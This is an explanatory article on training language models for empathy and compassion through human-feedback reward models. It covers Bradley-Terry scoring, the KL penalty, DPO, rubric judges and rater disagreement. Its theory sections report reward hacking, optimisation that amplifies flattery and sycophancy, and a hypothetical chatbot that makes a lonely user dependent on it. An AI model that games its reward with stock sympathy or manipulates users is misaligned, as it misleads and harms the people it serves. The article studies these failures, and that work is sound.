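# Training language models for compassion and other subjective qualities: reward models and how they fail

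## How human judgements become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but nobody knows how to write as a program. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's responses, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its responses score well with the second. The usual target is helpfulness, but the same procedure can aim at empathy, compassion, warmth, humour or a particular character.

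The *policy* is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *reward model* is a model that developers train on human or AI judgements to score responses. The score is a proxy for the quality they want, such as compassion, and most of the difficulties in this subject arise because the two can differ. The difference can be close to zero for a mathematics problem, because a program can check the answer, but there is no correct answer against which a program could check a reply to a grieving person.

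### From responses to a score

The procedure usually starts with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses without a reward. Developers give this model a prompt and sample two responses, which differ because sampling is random. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a preference pair.

A score out of ten would carry more information than a choice between responses, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried scores first. But two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. Asking labellers to choose between responses avoids much of these problems.

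The reward model then has to turn choices into scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score therefore has no natural zero. A score of 4 means that raters would probably choose the reply over one that scores 2 on the same prompt, not that the reply is "compassionate" in any absolute sense.

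To build the reward model, developers take a language model, often the SFT model itself, and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. For each preference pair, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so the network changes more when the rater picks B, the less probable choice. Developers usually make only one pass through the data because further passes overfit.

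Developers can test whether the probabilities are accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared score differences with raters' choices on pairs held out of training. The two matched closely for a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, but a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The test covers only responses that resemble the training data.

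### Training the policy against the score

Now the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Without some restraint the policy can end up producing incoherent text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's response probabilities move from those of the model it started as. The quantity to maximise is:

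average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the policy gives a response and q is the probability that the starting model gave it. With β at 0.1, the penalty for a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points of score.

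*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The starting model gives a plain one 90% of the time and a tender one 10% of the time, and the tender one scores one point higher. The tender reply's probability rises to 23% with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and 99.96% with β at 0.1. These figures would be the same if the reply earned its extra point for containing the word "sorry" rather than for its tenderness.

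Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked their labellers only about style.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, judges a response against the score that an additional network estimates it will get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network and compares responses with one another. The algorithm samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Near-ties like these cannot arise when a verifier gives 1 to a correct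 answer and 0 to a wrong one, the setting that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. They can arise with a graded score for empathy, and dividing by the standard deviation then turns differences of hundredths of a point, which may be pure noise, into a full-sized training signal.

### Early targets: style, then helpfulness

One of the first experiments with this pipeline had a subjective target, though it used a model far smaller and weaker than current ones. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" way. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and chose the best. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment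 and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the same results. The researchers also trained a model with rewards from an automatic sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. The model trained on human choices beat this one in 77% of comparisons.

In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. They had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the reversed reward favoured it. By the end of the run, the model wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

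Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the same method to open conversation in 2022, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one task, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In another, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmful", and the crowdworkers mostly applied their own understanding of the words. A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, so a score for one good quality can rank responses in nearly the reverse order for another. Training on both sets of judgements together largely fixed this.

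### Alternatives to a learned score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy under a given score can be inverted to find the score for which a given policy would be best. That score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, with the same kind of loss used for a reward model. If the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the implied chance that a rater prefers the chosen one is 0.53, and training continues to widen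 the gap. DPO needs no sampling during training, takes less compute than PPO and is more stable. The raters' judgements still determine everything it rewards, but it produces no stand-alone score that people can inspect.

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt, often with a written rubric, to score or compare responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early step in this direction, started with assistants trained on human labels for helpfulness and used AI feedback as the training signal for harmlessness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by level of detail, from a single overall verdict to separate scores for several dimensions to lists of yes-or-no items. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used lists, with a strong model writing 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. Criteria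 were weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In one version, a judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share met. A response that met one essential criterion and avoided one pitfall but missed one important point would earn 1.9 out of 2.6, or 0.73. The researchers used rubric-based rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt. The version that worked best gave the judge the whole list and asked for one overall score. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, it beat training on a judge's score without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each prompt. A reward model can also use a rubric. The one in *EduAlign* (2025) takes a rubric as part of its input and returns separate scores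 from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity.

A simulated user can judge replies as the person receiving them. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays a person with feelings about the conversation, and this simulated person's emotion score is the reward. The policy is rewarded for its effect on the simulated user, and no one has to pay raters. *RLVER* describes such rewards as verifiable. Researchers can check the score against the simulator's own procedure, but this doesn't show whether a real person in the same position would have felt any better.

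### What makes a quality subjective

Subjective qualities have no answer key, and a rubric does not supply one by itself. Gunjal and colleagues had their rubric criteria written with access to reference answers. When they withheld those answers, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. Medicine has reference answers, but there is none for consoling a widower.

Raters also disagree, sometimes for legitimate reasons. When Ziegler's labellers chose the happiest of four continuations, pairs of them agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers, who had designed the task and were trying to be consistent, agreed 62% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of two-way choices, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement comes from haste or carelessness, which more labels can average out, and some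 comes from differences in preference, but an agreement rate cannot separate the two. For example, one person may find a joke at a funeral consoling while another finds it insulting, and both may be reporting their preferences accurately.

The right response also depends on who receives it, and the rater is usually someone else. Bai's crowdworkers wrote the messages whose replies they judged, but a paid worker who invents a bereavement for a task is in a different position from someone who is bereaved. The data also came mostly from a small group, as the roughly 20 most prolific workers produced about 80% of it.

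Finally, the surface signs of these qualities are easy to produce. In one passage from the sentiment experiment, frightened people arrive at a police station. Three random continuations by the trained model all contain a smile, while none of the three from the untrained model does. The trained model had learned to express happiness through smiles, and the labellers had rewarded it. Smiles do little harm in a story, but the equivalent in a conversation about suffering is a stock phrase of sympathy. Raising the score without delivering the quality is known as reward hacking. Designers of rubrics now try to forbid the obvious forms. *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs the judge model in one prompt not to reward "generic reassurance", and in another to value substance over tone. Such an instruction would be hard to apply to warmth, which is mostly a matter of tone.

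Regrading the same responses with a different judge can help show whether a higher score reflects better responses. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on rubric rewards for following complicated instructions. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. The follow-up test used a second judge but also generated new responses, so it could not show how much the gain depended on the original judge.

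### Warmth, empathy and compassion

People use these three words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and a reward that defines them just as loosely will train whichever quality raters or judges notice first. For example, a user might write: "My dad moved into a care home on Monday. I've been every day and I still drive home feeling I've dumped him there."

Warmth is the friendly, caring tone of a response. A reply with warmth and little else might be: "Oh, I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard! You're obviously an amazing, devoted person, and I'm always here if you want to talk." Almost none of it would need to change if the user had written about a failed driving test instead of the care home. It also praises the user on very little evidence, which makes it close to sycophancy, meaning agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

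Empathy means recognising another person's feelings and situation and conveying that understanding. For example, a model might reply, "You've gone every day, and each time you get in the car it still feels like leaving him behind. The visits don't seem to touch the guilt, maybe because the guilt is about Monday." This reply is specific to one user's message, and only that user would know if it were mistaken.

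Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a disposition to relieve it. A compassionate reply might read: "The drive home sounds like the worst of it. The last you see of him is the moment you leave, so it might help to ask the staff how he is half an hour later. Could you stay through supper once or twice this week? And is anyone at home when you get back?" This reply shows some empathy, since its suggestions depend on understanding what is painful for the user, but its tone is fairly plain. A compassionate reply can be even less warm, such as a brusque one telling someone with chest pain to stop typing and call an ambulance.

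All three definitions concern what a response does, and none requires the model to feel anything. A rater can recognize warmth in a single sentence, but judging empathy requires comparing the reply with the user's message. Compassion is harder to score because it is a disposition that appears only over many situations, including those in which relieving suffering requires something unwelcome. A score for a single reply therefore measures it only indirectly. A preference pair loses more information because it records which reply the rater chose but not why. If a rater picks the first reply over the third for its opening words, the reward model receives the same data as if the rater had thought the first reply kinder.

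### Three senses of drift

Researchers use "drift" for three different changes, and a remedy for one can cause another.

The policy can drift away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. The reward model stays fixed, but its score no longer measures the same thing, because nobody judged text of the new kind. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, and training moves the policy towards such responses. They also saw marked failures once scores went far beyond the usual range. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means a better response. The KL penalty slows this drift, and fresh judgements of the policy's current output help to correct it. How much fresh judgements help depends on the target. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, they made no visible difference for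 sentiment or descriptiveness, but for summaries of Reddit posts, labellers clearly preferred the policy trained with them.

The reward model can also drift, because it is retrained on new judgements. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times within a run, and Bai and colleagues did so roughly every week for about five weeks. The same reply may get a different score after retraining. The human judgements can change too. Ziegler's labellers adjusted their marks to the output in front of them, and Bai's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. A rise in the average score over such a period can therefore come partly from a better policy and partly from changes in scoring, which is one reason to have people compare the old and new policies side by side.

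The third change comes later, when the trained quality fades or spreads under further training. Developers usually train a model in several stages. Some try to instil compassion through midtraining, which is further training on documents after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant, and the effect may wear off during later stages. It may also spread to situations where nobody wanted it, as when a model trained to console people consoles someone who has asked for help with a tax form. Bai and colleagues have an early, reassuring result on the survival of a different trait. Models that had first learned to write Python code got better at programming after training for helpfulness and harmlessness. However, programming tests would have exposed a loss of skill at once, and detecting a loss of compassion would require a trustworthy measure of compassion.

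## What theory predicts when raters disagree and the score is imperfect

Some failures of reward training would remain even if developers had unlimited judgements and a perfect optimiser. Theorists study these failures by assuming that nothing else goes wrong, so their results may not hold when those assumptions are false. For a quality such as compassion, the doubtful assumptions are about how the score's errors are distributed, which replies raters compare, and whether a conversation changes what a person wants.

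### How optimisation magnifies an error

The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has a short proof. For one prompt, write q for a reply's starting probability, p for its new probability and r for its score. The quantity to maximise is the sum, over all replies, of p × (r − β ln(p/q)). Now let p* be q × e^(r/β) divided by Z, the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β ln(p*/q) + β ln Z, and substituting this for r turns the whole sum into:

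β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p* is the single best policy.

Suppose a model answers a message about grief with a plain reply 90% of the time, a caring reply 9% of the time and formulaic flattery 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| | Plain | Caring | Flattering | Average score |
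|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 |
| β = 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 |

As the penalty weakens, the caring reply's share rises to a peak of 32% when β is about 0.44, then nearly all of that share goes to the flattering reply. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. This can happen even if the reward model isn't faulty, because most raters may have chosen the flattering reply over the caring one.

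Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. It applies to any trait that a reply either has or lacks, and compares the average of e^(score/β) over the starting model's replies with the trait to the average over those without it. The best policy shows the trait more often than the starting model did exactly when the first average is higher. Under weak optimisation, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two kinds of reply. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest, so a trait can become more common even if replies with it score worse on average.

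The same analysis traces sycophancy to the raters. If they tend to choose replies that agree with a user's false belief over replies that correct it, a reward model that fits their choices will score agreement higher. Raters who don't share the belief may still pick the agreeing reply because it feels more supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, as Bai's crowdworkers did, because that person may hold the false belief.

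They tested the link between scores and behaviour on factual questions in which a user pressed for a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Agreement was easy to tell from correction because each question had a right answer, but a message about grief has no right answer that would separate supporting someone from agreeing with them.

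Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making a trait more common. In the grief example with β at 0.25, this penalty takes 1.56 points off the flattering reply, which returns flattery to 1% and gives the caring reply 84%. The calculation assumes a detector that recognises flattery every time. A real detector would make errors that the policy could learn to exploit.

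### When the KL penalty is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when the KL penalty protects against errors in the score. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and find that the protection depends on how rare very large errors are among the starting model's replies.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion replies. A policy that produces them once in a hundred replies raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts only about 0.015 points. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 replies also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance of an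 error above t fell as e^−t instead, either policy would have a divergence of about 10.

With heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. Such a policy behaves like the starting model in nearly every conversation, so average quality stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think the divergence would more likely grow along with the score, in which case true quality might also rise.

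They also proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But quality and error are unlikely to be independent for compassion. A stock phrase of sympathy raises the score because it resembles compassion, and a model that relies on such phrases is probably paying less attention to the user. The scores in the grief example have no extreme values, yet the penalty still fails at β = 0.25 because the highest score belongs to a poor reply.

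A reward model can favor the wrong replies even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose it scores very good and very bad replies exactly right but makes random errors on middling ones. If those errors are large enough, nearly all the highest-scoring replies will be middling ones that it overrated by chance.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that were roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of about 13. They therefore suspect that the overoptimisation seen in experiments comes from dependence between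 error and quality. Scores from a judge that marks replies from 0 to 5 cannot have heavy tails, but their error can still depend on quality.

### How disagreement becomes a ranking

So far we have assumed that each reply has one true quality, which the score measures well or badly. When raters want different things, it is less clear what the score should measure. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or how they read the instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of comparisons it would win against the other replies, averaged over raters.

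The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising a reply's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores must rank replies in the same order as the actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any reply any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for any pool of replies, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears in the pool.

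Suppose someone asks whether the poem they wrote for their mother's funeral is any good. The possible replies are reassurance, kind candour and bluntness. Of the raters, 60% rank reassurance first, kind candour second and bluntness last. The other 40% think the writer deserves an honest answer, so they rank kind candour first, bluntness second and reassurance last.

If developers compare only reassurance with kind candour, reassurance wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If they compare all three pairs equally often, reassurance still wins 60% of its comparisons, but kind candour wins 70% because it wins 40% against reassurance and 100% against bluntness. Bluntness wins 20%. The fitted scores are 1.55 for kind candour, 1.24 for reassurance and 0 for bluntness. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer kind candour to reassurance, but only 40% do.

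The raters' preferences were the same in both cases, and only the set of replies they compared changed. If developers draw both members of each pair at random from a pool, kind candour scores higher than reassurance once blunt replies make up more than a fifth of the pool. A model that produces many paraphrases of the same blunt answer can push the share above a fifth, and Halpern and colleagues count this sensitivity to near-duplicates among the main weaknesses of such scores. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a fix from 2025 that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss.

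Training can move the share in the other direction. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that, unlike the candidates in an election, a model's replies change while developers collect the votes. If the policy learns to avoid bluntness, raters see fewer blunt replies. Once the share drops below a fifth, a retrained reward model will rank reassurance highest.

Data cleaning can also reverse the ranking. Developers often collect several judgements of a pair of replies and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Reassurance then comes first because it beats both other replies by 60 to 40, while kind candour beats only one.

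The Borda ranking favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. Whether that is bad depends on the quality being trained. It looks sensible for the poem, where nobody ranks kind candour last, but it could work very badly for humour, because jokes that offend no one are often not funny.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose a plain remark at a funeral is worth 0 points to every mourner, while a joke is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest. The joke is better on average. At a second funeral, the joke is worth 1 to half the mourners and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. Mourners at both funerals split evenly between the joke and the plain remark, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish the two funerals. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same numbers to prove that comparisons cannot in general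 reveal which reply has the highest average value. They also showed that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the disagreement is random noise with the same spread for every reply.

Voting theory also shows that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour reassurance claimed to like bluntness better than kind candour, kind candour's win rate would drop from 70% to 40%, and reassurance would come first with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot they rely on might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions one countermeasure, a learning method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves raters little to gain from misreporting.

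Sometimes no ranking agrees with every majority preference. If a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Borda count, the three replies tie. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form. Real preferences about consolation are surely more orderly. The same paper cites a more encouraging result from 2025, that reward learning does match majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the poem example, though, that evaluator would belong to the minority 40% of the time.

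Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because they have to generalise from features that replies share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example constructed by Ge and colleagues in which the score is a weighted sum of features. The best-fitting weights rank one reply above another even though every rater prefers the second. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a reweighted loss that prevents this.

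### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model should output a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives a mean and a variance, and in another it assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than a random draw from B's. Training fits the distributions to the raters' choices, much as before.

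This works well on the poem. The only distributions that reproduce all three results put reassurance above both other replies 60% of the time and below both 40% of the time, with kind candour always ahead of bluntness. The reward model can therefore identify reassurance as the reply raters disagree about. One pair would not be enough, because a 60–40 split could come from a wide spread in either reply's scores.

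To test the idea, the researchers used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the result. With the mean-and-variance version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed, so the method detected the hidden disagreement without being given any information about it.

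They then tried the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32% of pairs when the researchers compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was then 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The researchers did not train a policy on the new scores, so these figures only describe how the reward models rank existing replies.

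This caution is better suited to preventing jailbreaks than to consoling people. In the poem example, the bottom 1% rule ranks reassurance last, behind a blunt reply that every rater considers worse than kind candour, even though 60% of raters put reassurance first. The rule would also penalise jokes, frank advice and anything else that divides people. The distribution doesn't record which people liked which reply, so the policy can't learn from it who wants reassurance. Because it is learned from comparisons, it also doesn't measure how badly a reply hurts those who dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the method recovers the true spread of opinion.

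*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) observes that standard training without a KL penalty gives everyone the reply with the highest Borda count. It proposes instead a policy that represents groups of raters in proportion to their size. This is fairer to the population as a whole but may not help the individual. For example, a mourner who needs reassurance gains little from a model that offers it at random 60% of the time.

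### When the conversation changes the person

All of these results take each person's preferences as fixed. Consolation often works by changing how someone feels, and a long series of conversations can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model in which a person moves between "cognitive states", which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own way of scoring the system's actions, and those actions can change which state the person is in.

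Suppose a lonely man wants a chatbot to encourage him to see his friends, and he rates each session of encouragement at 1. If the chatbot instead persuades him that only it understands him, he rates the first such session at −2. He then comes to depend on the chatbot and rates each later session of this kind at 3. Over three sessions, encouragement earns 3 points and fostering dependence earns 4, and the gap widens with each further session. In theory, a system trained to maximise the ratings he gives at the time will therefore make him dependent.

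Scoring everything by his opinion at the end is worse still. The dependent man would rate even the first session at 3, so making him dependent already scores higher after a single session. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF close to this objective, because raters compare replies after reading them, when flattery, an air of authority or missing information may already have swayed them. The simulated user in *RLVER* raises a similar concern, since the policy is rewarded for changing that user's emotions.

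Using the man's original preferences would rule out dependence here, but the same rule can lock people into preferences they would be better off without. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy thinking. The chatbot learns to encourage that thinking, even if he would have come to question it without the chatbot. The rule doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In another of their examples, a man longs to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition turns him into someone who hates being one.

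Shortening the period over which the system collects reward removes some of these incentives, because manipulation that takes ten sessions can't increase the reward when the reward covers only one. Other kinds of manipulation work immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention now but reduces trust later, so only a longer period gives the system an incentive to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. This protects the lonely man from manipulation, but it could also forbid telling a drinker that he has a problem, if his present self would rather not hear it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to decide which kinds of influence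 are acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume full knowledge of people's preferences and how these change, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in real conversations.

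## Studies of how people judge empathy and compassion

Anyone training a model for empathy has to decide whose judgement of it to use. The person who receives a reply knows whether it felt understanding but may not know whether it was good advice. A bystander who reads the exchange later is less easily swayed by flattery but has to guess what the recipient felt. A clinician may notice that a reply soothes someone today but prolongs their problem for months, but clinicians are expensive. Crowd workers are cheap enough to hire to judge tens of thousands of replies. They usually judge as bystanders or by imagining themselves in the recipient's place.

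### Choices in collecting judgements

Raters can score each reply separately or choose between two. Ziegler and colleagues stopped using scores because raters used the scale differently from one another. But a choice between two replies doesn't record whether the rater thought both were poor.

Developers can give raters written criteria for empathy or let them use their own judgement. Raters' own judgement captures what people ordinarily mean by "empathetic", but one rater may reward a friendly tone and another a useful suggestion. Written criteria reduce this inconsistency, but whoever writes them decides what counts as empathy.

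Longer replies often contain more help, so a rater who prefers one may be responding to the help rather than the empathy. Researchers can avoid this by comparing replies of similar length and practical content. This works for warmth and fairly well for empathy, but poorly for compassion. The compassionate reply to the user whose father had moved into a care home differed from the warm one mainly in what it suggested, and matching their content would remove that difference.

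Raters usually judge a reply right after reading it. A later judgement could consider what happened next, such as whether the user phoned the care home and slept better, but by then many other things will also have affected the user.

Developers also have to combine the raters' judgements. Taking the median keeps a single careless score from skewing the result. A majority vote shows which reply won but not by how much, and it can change which reply ranks first, as it did with the funeral poem. An individual reward model predicts each rater's choices separately, so it can learn that some people want reassurance about the poem and others want candour. It needs many judgements from each rater, and it helps a new user only if developers can work out which raters that user resembles.

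### Agreement on order

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of empathy in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a study of whether warmth makes models less accurate. They built about 1,000 cases, some of them everyday messages about troubles such as grief, burnout or money, and others factual questions with a reference answer. For each message, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with similar practical content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. The researchers then balanced the lengths of GPT-4o's two replies and toned down stock apologies and reassurances.

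In one case, a user has packed all the kitchen utensils before a move and has no fork for a takeaway. Both main replies suggest chopsticks or borrowing from a neighbour. The empathetic reply says this is frustrating and easy to overlook, and tells the user not to be too hard on themselves. The colder one says these things happen to everyone and proposes a cleaned pencil as a skewer. The contrast is fairly subtle, since some people might find "these things happen to everyone" consoling.

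Participants rated single replies for empathy from 1 to 5. Each reply received three to five ratings, and the researchers took the median. Participants differed widely in how high their ratings were and how much of the scale they used, but they generally rated the empathetic replies higher than the other two kinds. Shi and colleagues therefore used the order of the replies instead of their scores to test automatic evaluators.

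The rating method makes that order less reliable than it could be. Each participant saw at most one reply to any message, so that nobody could compare the versions directly, and the two medians in a pair therefore come from different people. Suppose half the participants are generous and would give the better reply 5 and the worse one 4, while the other half are strict and would give them 3 and 2. Everyone agrees on the order. But with three raters per reply, there is a one-in-four chance that most raters of the better reply are strict and most raters of the worse one are generous. The medians are then 3 and 4, which reverses the order.

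Using five raters per reply instead of three would leave the chance of ranking the replies in the wrong order at one in four, because the majority of each group is still equally likely to be strict or generous. With averages instead of medians, the order would be wrong 11% of the time with three raters and 5% with five. The same people could also rate both replies some weeks apart, which would cancel out their strictness while still making it difficult for them to compare the replies directly.

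### Testing automatic evaluators

Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so researchers use automatic evaluators and check them against human judgements. Shi and colleagues tested two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, along with an older warmth score computed from the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to text. They also trained four encoders, small networks that read a text and output a score, on about 45,000 rated texts. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each evaluator ranked in the same order as people did.

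| Evaluator | Empathetic v. colder reply, everyday | Empathetic v. colder reply, factual | Empathetic v. short neutral reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 54.5 | 70.0 | 99.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 71.0 | 98.7 | 77.9 |
| Encoder, regression with ranking | 51.5 | 72.0 | 97.7 | 78.0 |
| Encoder, regression | 53.5 | 68.0 | 97.0 | 77.7 |
| Encoder, five-level classifier | 53.5 | 75.0 | 90.7 | 75.7 |
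| Encoder, regression with ranking, rescaled | 50.0 | 65.0 | 85.3 | 70.2 |
| Older warmth score | 43.0 | 66.0 | 11.7 | 31.2 |

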